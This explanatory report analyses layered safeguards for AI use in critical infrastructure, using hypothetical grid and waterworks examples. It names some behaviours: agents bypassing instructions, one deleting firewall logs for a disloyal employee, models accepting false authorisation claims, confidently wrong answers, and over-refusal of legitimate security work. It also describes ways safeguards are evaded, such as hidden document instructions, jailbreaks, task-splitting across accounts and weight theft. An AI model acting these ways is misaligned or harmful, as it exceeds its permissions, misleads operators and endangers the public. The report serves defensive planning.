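Copies of one model are likely to fail together. In a forecasting experiment, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. These results come from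 forecasting rather than safety testing, but they make it less surprising that a second vendor added so little in Yang's safety test.

Hard cases can produce the same pattern even when the checks share no component. Suppose that two checks never miss an alteration in the easier half of altered documents, and each independently misses 20% of the harder half. Each check then misses 10% of all altered documents. Both miss the same 2%, twice the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates, because all their mistakes fall in the harder half. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that researchers can mistake this effect for a real dependence between models. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess shared misses to difficulty, depending on the method, and concludes that the data can't establish the true share.

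Under both explanations, the grid company would be better protected by adding a calculation based on live measurements from the power lines than by adding a second judge. A second judge would read the same plausible document as the first and might find it equally convincing, whereas the calculation doesn't depend on how convincing the document is.

### Shared causes in the grid company

Layers can fail for the same reason if, for example, the monitor is built on the same model as the assistant. The table lists other shared causes of failure that the grid company could look for.

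| Shared cause | What could fail together | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One model | The assistant and the monitor that reviews its advice | A check that uses fixed rules or physical measurements |
| One cloud supplier | The assistant, the monitor and the online manuals that staff need when both are down | Local copies of the manuals |
| One identity system | The document check, the approval step and the monitor's settings, all through one stolen administrator account | A separate login for approvals |
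| One overworked team | The engineer on duty, the second approver and the person who reads the alerts | An approver who isn't on the same shift |

Methods used to train a model can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai assessed seven AI safety methods against seven conditions in which they might fail. Methods that are easy to add to today's models, such as training on feedback from humans or from another AI, shared almost all of these conditions. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model learned to behave well in training but acted differently in new situations. The analysis is theoretical and its ratings are tentative, but it gives operators good reason not to count each of a developer's training methods as a separate layer.

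The estimate of once in 2,000 years gets worse if the origin check and the second engineer also become less reliable. An attacker with a stolen administrator account could mark the altered document as genuine, which raises the origin check's failure probability from 0.1 to 1. During a storm, a tired second engineer might approve the action 80% of the time instead of 20%. With the load calculation still reading the altered notes, the estimate is now 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.05, or 0.02 a year. The expected frequency has risen from once in 20,000 years at the start to once in 50, even though the company still has all four layers and the interlock is as reliable as before.

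The human layer also affects how well the automated ones appear to work. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. The judge missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as caught, and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is right only if somebody has time to review each referral properly.

Adding layers can increase false alarms, because any one layer can raise one. Three independent layers that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless actions will together flag almost 6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a seven-layer stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the results for the separate layers. A new monitor that sends the control room too many alerts could therefore weaken the approval step enough to reduce overall protection.

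### What happens after many attempts

A layer's failure probability describes one attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time let through 0.1% of attempts. An attacker then has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 1,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures are shared by all three, 1.07% of attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises to 66%.

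Automation makes large numbers of attempts affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168. At that price, 1,000 runs would cost $168,000, which is too much for a vandal but perhaps not for a criminal group that expects a ransom.

Limiting the number of attempts can help as much as strengthening a layer. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the operator or developer detects the attacker and blocks them after 20 attempts, the attacker's overall chance of success falls from 63% to 2%. The calculation for a single attempt leaves out this effect, so an operator who relies on it alone will undervalue account closures and lockouts.

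Real attempts are seldom independent. A fixed rule that blocks a command once will block it every time, so repeating the command achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than the formula predicts. The 63% figure is useful mainly as a warning that a small chance of success per attempt can become a large one over a campaign.

### Where a physical limit ranks

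The calculations so far treat layers as interchangeable. Ziosi and colleagues instead apply a product-safety ranking to AI, taken from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in standards. It places protections built into the product above guards, because built-in protections will probably keep working, while guards can fail or people can get round them. The table shows roughly how the ranking's three steps fit AI safeguards, and how they would look on the chlorine line.

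| Order in Guide 51 | Closest AI safeguards in Ziosi and colleagues' order | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Filtering the training data, then changing the model | A pump too small to deliver a harmful dose |
| Guards and protective devices | Monitoring and filters around the model | A chlorine sensor that stops the pump |
| Information for use | Documentation and incident reports | A warning next to the assistant's recommendation |

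For a developer, the AI column makes sense because the model is the product. Even for developers, though, Ziosi and colleagues doubt that anyone can rank the measures by effectiveness in advance. Early evidence suggests that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring complex scientific knowledge but works poorly against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

For preventing an overdose, the small pump is a safer design than any change to the model. It can't overdose the water whether the command comes from a model, a hacker or a tired employee, and it is just as effective on the thousandth attempt as on the first. It also shares almost no causes of failure with the software. A change to the model's training protects the town only while the waterworks uses that model, which the supplier may replace next year, and does nothing if an attacker reaches the controller some other way.

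However, the small pump can't prevent a dose that is too low. It also won't be practical if the river is sometimes so dirty that the plant needs a very high dose. The waterworks would then have to rely on a sensor and an automatic stop, which Guide 51 ranks second.

The bottom of the order, where ecosystem-level measures sit, also needs adjusting for infrastructure. Documentation and software repairs are both ecosystem-level measures, but documentation only informs users. Repairing a flaw in software that hundreds of plants run removes the weakness itself, which is much closer to safe design. An operator should therefore give more weight to whether a measure removes the hazard, contains it or only warns about it than to the level it belongs to.

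### Are the numbers worth calculating?

A sceptic could say that this arithmetic is falsely precise, since an attacker looks for the one document or command that every layer will miss. A low average failure rate is little help if they find it. Yang warns operators not to assume that a good result for a combination of gates protects against this kind of search. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence in depth as helpful but unlikely to be enough by itself, because it concentrates on preventing accidents. Ziosi and colleagues add that a numerical risk score can hide how uncertain its inputs are.

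The grid example supports the objection, since changing only the assumptions moved its estimate from once in 20,000 years to once in 50. Nobody should give either figure to a regulator as a forecast of attacks. But the exercise also showed which assumptions mattered: that the load calculation had its own data, that one account couldn't override the document check, and that the second engineer was alert. The company can investigate each of these without knowing how often anyone will attack. If altered documents are ten times as common as the company guessed, every estimate in the example rises tenfold, but separating the load calculation from the altered notes still reduces the risk by the same factor.

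For deliberate attacks, the company can assume that the attacker has a particular foothold, such as the stolen administrator account, and set the failure probability of every layer within the attacker's reach to 1. In the grid example, this leaves only the second engineer and the interlock. The company should then pay for a test of the interlock, or a load calculation that uses separate data, before it pays for another AI monitor that the same account could switch off.

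## Choosing safeguards in the model and in the developer's service

The grid company can test its own interlock, but no operator can build the layer that acts when an attacker asks a model for help. Only the model's developer can do that. It can filter what the model learns from, train it to refuse, try to remove knowledge afterwards, screen requests and answers, monitor accounts and suspend users. The table sorts these safeguards into the categories that the Frontier Model Forum uses. (Its remaining category, ecosystem mitigations, covers help that developers give to other defenders.)

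| Safeguard | Forum's category | Level | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Capability limitation | Model | What the model learns |
| Refusal training | Behavioural alignment | Model | How the model responds |
| Unlearning | Capability limitation | Model | What the model still knows after training |
| Classifiers | Detection and intervention | System | A single exchange |
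| Account monitoring | Detection and intervention | System | A user's behaviour over time |
| Suspension | Intervention and access control | System | The user's access |

### A request that a defender and an attacker might both make

Suppose someone uploads the firmware, or built-in software, of the waterworks' chlorine controller to a model. They ask whether anyone on the plant network could change the dose without a password, and they request a working test to prove it. The waterworks' security contractor needs to know this because the manufacturer stopped issuing updates long ago. An attacker inside the office network would want the same information and could use the contractor's test to carry out the attack.

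According to the Frontier Model Forum, malicious intent is very difficult to detect in cybersecurity. Screening often has to take account of who is asking, what the target is and whether the help would remove an obstacle that stops most attackers. Here the target and the obstacle are the same for both people, so they differ only in identity, which the wording of the request doesn't reveal.

### Filtering the training data

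Before training, a developer can use keyword lists and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to find and remove material such as detailed attack methods from the training data. This is meant to hinder outsiders who know little about industrial control, because a model trained without that material can give them less help with attacking a controller.

The contractor loses the same knowledge. In a separate report on safeguards in general, the Frontier Model Forum warns that removing everything with a possible harmful use would make models much less useful for legitimate security work. It also says that a model can work out a dangerous method from harmless pieces, and that a user can supply missing knowledge during the conversation. For example, an attacker who has the controller's manual can upload it.

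Filtering is also hard to do well. Ziosi and colleagues cite its cost, filter errors, damage to the quality of the remaining data, and the many languages of internet text as difficulties. Whether a passage is harmful often depends on context that a filter may not have.

Cyber skill can also grow without special training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, states that the company didn't deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. In one test, the model received known crashes in the Firefox browser and had to write a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. With its safeguards off, Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks the skill probably came from general improvements in capability. Leaving out cyber exercises is a weaker measure than filtering out cyber documents,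 so the result is only indirect evidence about filtering. But it suggests that a developer would have to remove a great deal of ordinary programming knowledge to keep a model from learning to attack software.

Unlike the developer's other safeguards, filtering keeps its effect when somebody copies the model. However, the early evidence for filtering comes mainly from complex scientific subjects.

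### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model examples of good answers to imitate, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, people or another AI system compare several answers, and training rewards the model for answers like the ones they prefer. For example, security experts might prefer an answer that explains how to prevent a database attack over one that shows how to carry it out.

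A newer variant, safe-completion training, rewards the model for giving the safe part of an answer. In response to the firmware request, the model might decline to write the test but explain how to isolate the controller and check its login settings. The contractor could use that advice to protect the plant but couldn't prove that the flaw was real, and the waterworks may need that proof before it pays for a shutdown.

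Refusal training addresses the outsider's route most directly. Similar training can help on the grid company's route, where the attacker hides instructions in a document. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 resists such instructions much better than Opus 4.8. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for this problem. Resistance to hidden instructions wouldn't help with a document that merely contains a false figure.

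The main weakness of the training is that it changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. The Frontier Model Forum cites earlier research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples was sometimes enough to undo it. People can also get round refusals with carefully worded requests. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition in 2025 that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Without the number of attempts, this figure doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that refusals fail many times when many people keep trying.

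False claims of permission are a more ordinary problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The contractor and the attacker could both say that they work for the waterworks, so a model will help both or neither, depending on whether it accepts such claims.

A model that refuses harmful requests more reliably may also refuse more harmless ones. In tests of cyber requests to its programming tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. This trade-off may not be inevitable, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while unnecessarily refusing fewer harmless ones. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own model across many kinds of request, so a utility can't assume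 that the result holds for questions about controllers.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove a particular ability from a finished model. The developer can train the model further to overwrite the knowledge behind that ability, or alter how the model stores and retrieves it. In false learning, a related method, the developer trains the model on plausible but wrong information about a dangerous subject. This seems a poor choice for a model that utilities will use, since an engineer could receive the wrong information too.

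Removing knowledge from a trained model serves the same purpose as filtering its training data, without the expense of training a new model. It also hinders defenders in a similar way, because the contractor needs much of the knowledge that the developer would want to remove. The Frontier Model Forum describes these removal methods as largely experimental and says developers don't widely use them against cyberattacks.

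Unlearning tends not to last, since determined users can restore the removed ability and the model may reconstruct it from related knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues consider durability the central unsolved problem, because a developer could release a model relying on a protection that later disappears. Until somebody shows that an unlearned ability stays gone after serious attempts to restore it, an operator shouldn't count unlearning as reducing risk.

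### Screening requests and answers

A classifier can check what the user asks, what the model answers, or both. Developers use three main types:

- A prompted classifier is a general language model with instructions to judge whether an exchange is harmful. It is easy to set up but slow and expensive at high volume.
- A custom-trained classifier is a model that the developer trains for this one job, using labelled examples. It takes longer to build but costs less to run, and can stop an answer while the main model is still writing it.
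- A probe is a small classifier that examines the main model's internal calculations. It adds almost no delay, but usually needs retraining for each new version of the model.

Developers can add fixed rules that look for known patterns in code. These rules miss anything that depends on context, but they may fail on different cases than the AI classifiers do, as the rule layer did in Yang's tests of agents.

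Anthropic screens Opus 5 traffic in two stages. A probe checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier, and the two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges and on attacks that automated testers generated, with extra weight on long tasks by agents.

The reason for a second stage is that harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious. A probe that flags 95 of these and 2% of the harmless ones produces almost 2,100 flags, and about 95% of them are false. If a second classifier confirms 90 of the 95 malicious requests but only 100 of the 2,000 harmless ones, the developer blocks 190 requests instead of nearly 2,100. (These figures are illustrative.)

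However, the developer now misses ten malicious requests instead of five. The second classifier checks only the requests that the probe flags, so it cannot catch what the probe misses, and it can release malicious requests that the probe caught. An operator should therefore count an arrangement like this as one layer with fewer false alarms, not as two independent layers.

#### Where developers draw the line

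Users at every level of access can have Opus 5 search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The model's classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine code that computers run, because attackers do this more often than defenders. The same rule applies to Fable 5.1. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI lets ordinary users of Astra review code for security but for now blocks exploit creation.

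This line works well for software companies, which have their own source code, but poorly for the waterworks, whose contractor has only the compiled firmware from a manufacturer that no longer maintains it. To have the blocks relaxed, the contractor would have to apply to one of the developers' vetted programmes for defenders.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. That figure includes justified blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it isn't a false-refusal rate. It also covers all users, and a security contractor would probably trigger the safeguards much more often than most users.

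Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. Because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepts that the safeguards will block some harmless work.

#### How well the classifiers hold

The Frontier Model Forum cites a test in which people spent thousands of hours trying and failing to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat Anthropic's classifiers on any question. Anthropic has also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak against Fable 5.1. Both results are encouraging, but they concern the worst kinds of failure, and an attacker with one question about one controller needs only a method that works for that question.

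Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests when its safeguards were off, but about the same when they were on. This suggests that the safeguards kept ordinary users from using the extra ability. It is less clear whether they would stop someone who was trying to get around them, because attackers can divide a harmful task into harmless-looking parts or spread it over several accounts, and a classifier that judges each exchange separately may miss the connection.

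### Monitoring accounts and suspending users

Developers can monitor accounts for patterns that no single request reveals. For example, a user might ask many increasingly specific questions in an hour about how to attack a controller, none harmful enough to trigger a classifier. Developers can run automated checks as the user works, keep logs for later analysis and have people review unclear cases.

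Honest work can produce the same pattern. A contractor who tests 20 utilities a year will ask about one controller after another in growing detail. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers find it hard to define abuse without flagging harmless research or invading users' privacy. Privacy matters especially to utilities, because their prompts may contain network plans or details of unrepaired weaknesses. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, authorised employees can read content that automatic checks have flagged.

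Ziosi and colleagues class monitoring mainly as detection and escalation, which doesn't reduce risk directly. An alert prevents harm only if it leads to a timely response, such as a block, a restriction or a human decision. The signals can also become less reliable as models and their users change.

The Zero Energy tests suggest how long a developer might have to stop an attack. The faster of the two OpenAI models that solved the range had a median run of 15.4 hours. An attack of that length that started at six in the evening would finish shortly before half past nine the next morning, too early for a reviewer who opened the alert at ten to stop it. Those runs had no cyber safeguards, and live classifiers might have stopped some of them. Still, a developer that relies on office-hours review can't count on stopping such an attack. OpenAI says that its added safeguards for Astra include monitoring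 that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, which is more useful than an alert alone.

Suspension cuts off the user, and in the outsider's route it limits the number of attempts. In the earlier example, blocking the attacker after 20 attempts reduced the chance of success from 63% to 2%. But if the attacker can open 50 accounts, they can make all 1,000 attempts, and the chance returns to 63%. The effectiveness of suspension therefore depends on how well the developer can recognise the same person under another name. Identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain, but users give up some privacy.

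Developers will sometimes suspend the wrong customer. If the contractor's tests look like an attack, or a criminal uses the utility's stolen password, the waterworks could lose its AI assistant during an incident it wanted help with. Its staff already need a way to work without the assistant, and the risk of suspension is another reason to practise it.

### Models outside the developer's control

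An attacker can avoid all of a developer's monitoring by using a model whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use, suspend users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Refusal training remains, but people with the weights can often remove it easily.

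In AISI's tests, the models had little safeguarding to remove. One open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, but not consistently enough to prevent the testing. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) obtained a similar result with Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network.

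#### How far open-weight models lag

AISI measured the lag by matching each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then comparing their release dates. It compared performance on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones".

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Gap in release dates |
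|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, based on results for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI has also given a range of 4 to 6 months, so an operator should plan for a gap of 4 months.

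AISI names several limits to the comparison:

- It probably underestimates the open models slightly, because the testers didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.
- The simulated networks are weaker evidence than the short tasks, since there are fewer of them.
- When a model stalls on a network, the result doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.
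- The estimate covers only cyber abilities, and doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Later results for Kimi K3 are consistent with a lag of some months. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models averaged 28.5. On another test, of 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable models gained it on an average of 20 flaws.

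Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put the release of comparable open-weight models between January and April 2027, though AISI's last caveat applies to any such date. Price may matter as much as timing. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker using a weaker model at $1.19 per attempt can make many more attempts for the same money.

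#### Stolen weights and other companies' models

Somebody who steals a closed model's weights escapes the developer's classifiers, monitoring and suspensions as completely as somebody who downloads an open model. Anthropic relies on these safeguards to separate its two newest models, Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can reach directly. The two have identical weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5.1 would also have Mythos 5.1.

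Developers publish less detail about how they protect weights, partly because the detail would help a thief. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption among OpenAI's measures. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. A thief can't use an encrypted copy without the key. But the developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so it also needs to limit who can access the machines that run the model.

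An outside attacker doesn't need to steal a model if another company offers a capable one with weaker safeguards. Protection against outside attackers therefore depends on the sufficiently capable service with the weakest safeguards, and the waterworks can't improve that protection by choosing the most careful supplier.

#### Honest mistakes at the plant

Refusals, cyber classifiers and account closures are designed to stop misuse. They do not check whether the assistant's answers are correct, so they would miss a wrong chlorine dose given confidently in response to an operator's sensible question.

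Newer models still make such mistakes. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. In a control room, a wrong answer may do far more harm than no answer, so an assistant that declines less often can be less safe even if its average score improves. Limits at the plant have to guard against these errors.

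### What to ask a developer

An operator that plans to use a developer's model in its own work should get written answers to the questions below before it relies on the developer's safeguards.

| Question | Why an operator needs the answer |
|---|---|
| Which requests about industrial control do you block at our level of access, and how will you tell us about changes? | The contractor may need help with compiled firmware, and developers move the line between models. |
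| How often do your safeguards miss harmful requests about control systems, and how often do they block harmless ones? | An average over all users says little about a utility. |
| Who tested the safeguards, and in what configuration? | The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the system as customers will use it, with all its safeguards working together. |
| What happens when a safeguard triggers? | The Executive Brief reports that Fable 5 quietly switched to another model, which the operator may never have tested. |
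| How long does it take you to act on an alert at night or at the weekend? | An automated attack can finish before the next working day. |
| Will you warn us before you suspend our account, and who can restore it? | Staff may depend on the assistant during an emergency. |
| Who can read our prompts, and how long do you keep them? | They may describe weaknesses in the plant. |
| If we train the model on our own data, do you repeat the safety tests? | Further training can weaken refusals. |
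| Who can copy the weights, and would you tell us about a theft? | A theft would put the model in the hands of attackers without its outer safeguards. |

A developer may have good reasons to keep some details from the public, but it can often show them to a customer in confidence or let an independent tester confirm them. If it won't do either, the operator should set the failure probability of that layer to 1 in its calculation for the assistant. For the outsider's route, that probability should be 1 however good the developer's answers are, because the attacker chooses which model to use.

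## Limiting what AI can do at an operator's site

The waterworks can decide what its own AI can reach, though it can't choose which model an attacker uses. Thapa and colleagues list the means of bounding a deployment: task-specific permissions, software between the AI and its tools, isolation from other systems, a way to undo changes, and human approval. They recommend bounded deployment as the default for any action that is high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible.

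The operator makes its decisions in order, because an early "no" makes the later questions unnecessary. It first decides whether a function needs AI at all, then whether the AI may read, advise or act, where the AI sits in the network, which tools it gets, who approves its actions and what takes over when it fails. The main official source is still the OT guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025. Documents from 2026 add stricter advice on connections, AI agents and running a plant in isolation.

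### Whether the function needs AI

CISA advises operators to compare AI with other technologies and to check first whether an established one would meet the need. The chlorine controller at the waterworks can already set the dose with a fixed formula based on water flow and the measured chlorine level. An AI model is worth considering only if it can predict something the formula misses, such as how heavy rain upstream will affect the water arriving six hours later.

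The guidance includes a fictional assessment of AI for maintaining an industrial generator. The system has to warn of a failure 30 days ahead. Before buying it, the company sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. The only risk the assessment lists is that staff replace a part too early. A real assessment should also include the risk that the model misses a failing part that staff have stopped inspecting because they trust the model.

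CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies co-wrote, is stricter about agents. It advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

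Many companies are instead expanding what AI can do at their sites. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026) describes early adopters using AI in the control of physical processes, and others exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee writes that pressure from boards and investors to adopt AI is shortening testing. He runs Dragos, which sells OT security, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. But an operator that declines to use AI may miss a fault, such as a worn bearing, that a model would have found before the pump failed.

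### Reading, advising and acting

Each step towards autonomy brings a benefit and a new way to fail.

| What the AI may do | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Read data and raise alerts | Finds failing equipment early | False alarms distract staff; plant data may leave the site |
| Advise | Speeds up decisions and helps less experienced staff | Staff may accept a plausible error |
| Act after a person approves | Saves work and avoids typing errors | Needs a path into the controls; approval can become a habit |
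| Act alone within fixed limits | Reacts faster than people can | An error can take effect before anyone notices |
| Act alone without fixed limits | Can respond to events that nobody planned for | Nobody can say what the worst outcome is |

The largest change comes when an assistant goes from advising to acting after approval. An assistant that only advises needs no connection to the controller, because an operator reads the recommendation and types in the new dose. Once the assistant can make the change itself, it has that connection, and an attacker who gets past the approval step can use it. If the dose changes only a few times a day, saving the operator some typing hardly justifies that risk.

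Letting an AI system act on its own is easier to justify where people would respond too slowly and the worst outcome would be minor. A model that shifts pumping to hours when electricity is cheap, while keeping tank levels within fixed limits, might meet both conditions. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved, and warns that problems can escalate before staff notice them.

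A small predictive model that always gives the same output for the same sensor readings is much easier to test than a language model, whose answer to the same question may vary. The stricter advice of May 2026 concerns agents built on language models, so it doesn't rule out the predictive models that some controllers already run.

### Where the AI sits in the network

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from the physical process up to the office. The table combines the AI uses that CISA gives for each level with examples from the waterworks.

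| Level | At the waterworks | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | Source of data |
| 1 | The chlorine controller | Small predictive models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Control-room screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | The historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business systems | Language models and agents, often working on exported data |

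The levels classify equipment by what it does, but they don't specify which machines may communicate. IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for industrial cybersecurity, covers this with zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between two zones. The waterworks could put its chlorine line in one zone, the historian in a second and the AI assistant in a third. A conduit would carry readings from the historian to the assistant, but none would run from the assistant to the chlorine line.

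NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026, asks for a written business case before any new connection. The business case should state why the plant needs the connection, what a compromise could do, whether the plant will come to depend on an outside service, and which senior person owns the risk. An AI supplier's request for "remote access for support" would need the same justification.

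#### One-way links

A data diode is a device that physically limits data to one direction. In the usual design, one side has a light source and the other a light detector, so no signal can return. LMU's *Data Diodes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes the standard arrangement, in which the sending side reads from the plant's historian and the receiving side writes the data to a copy outside the plant network. Office applications, which could include an AI assistant, query only the copy.

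Someone who takes over the assistant then has no electronic route through the one-way data diode to the controller. But the receiving side can't ask for lost data again, and the supplier can't use the link to repair anything inside the plant. The diode also doesn't keep the exported data secret, and CISA and its partners regard network diagrams and control logic as valuable to attackers for years. An operator can also still act on bad advice from the assistant.

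A cheaper arrangement is for the plant to start every connection itself, which the NCSC recommends for OT connections generally. The plant then needs no open port for outsiders, though unlike a one-way link, this still lets replies come back. If a supplier must get in, it should connect to a gateway in a buffer zone, and the gateway should check and record the session and pass it on.

The gateway is more important because the chlorine controller is old. The NCSC advises operators to treat obsolete products as untrusted and not to use them as security controls. A controller that accepts commands from any machine on the network can't check whether a command came from an engineer, so newer equipment in front of it has to check.

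Official advice now extends zero trust to OT. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*, reports that the US guide of April 2026 combines zones and conduits with stronger checks on identity and access. The US National Security Agency followed with its own guidance, mainly for national security and defence systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. For the waterworks, this means the AI shouldn't get access to the historian just by being on the plant network. It needs its own login, which staff can cancel.

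### Permissions and tools

An agent can do only what its tools and permissions allow, even if someone persuades it to attempt more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has permission to write almost anywhere. A disloyal employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee isn't allowed to delete the logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem.

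Either of two changes would have prevented it. The agent could have had permission to install updates but not to touch the logs, or the system could have checked the employee's rights as well as the agent's. The system should make that check at every request. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker exploits a permission that an agent keeps relying on, although the system checked it only at start-up.

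Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce limits such as "never change the dose by more than half a unit". These limits can also appear in the model's instructions, but the agencies warn that agents may bypass such instructions in pursuit of a goal. Thapa and colleagues propose a "runtime assurance envelope", which specifies what an AI component may observe, recommend, change or operate, which conditions it must never violate, and when it must hand over to a person.

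Suppose the waterworks did let its assistant adjust the chlorine. The gateway might accept only settings between 2 and 4 units and changes of no more than 0.5 an hour. Moving from one end of the range to the other would take four hours, which leaves time for a laboratory sample. (These figures, like the others for the waterworks, are invented.)

Fixed limits can still allow an unsafe setting. If the river is dirty and the water needs a setting of 3.5, the gateway will accept 2.5 even though that setting lets bacteria through. The envelope therefore also needs a condition on the result, such as a minimum chlorine level measured by a sensor that the assistant can't adjust.

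### Who approves an action

Almost all of the official advice includes human approval. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want to keep it for high-impact actions. Approval works only if the person would notice a mistake, and experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking, give reason to doubt that they would.

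In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid performed worse than those without it. Those with the aid missed events it didn't flag and followed its wrong recommendations even though accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

Adding a second person may not solve the problem. In a 2000 follow-up, *Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?*, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed, but not the number of events they missed.

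These were laboratory simulations with simple aids, so we can't use them to estimate the error rate in a control room with a language model. Thapa and colleagues expect persuasive outputs to make the problem worse, but report no experiment testing this. The results still cast doubt on the 20% figure used earlier for the grid company's second engineer. If both engineers see the same confident recommendation, the second approval may stop much less than that.

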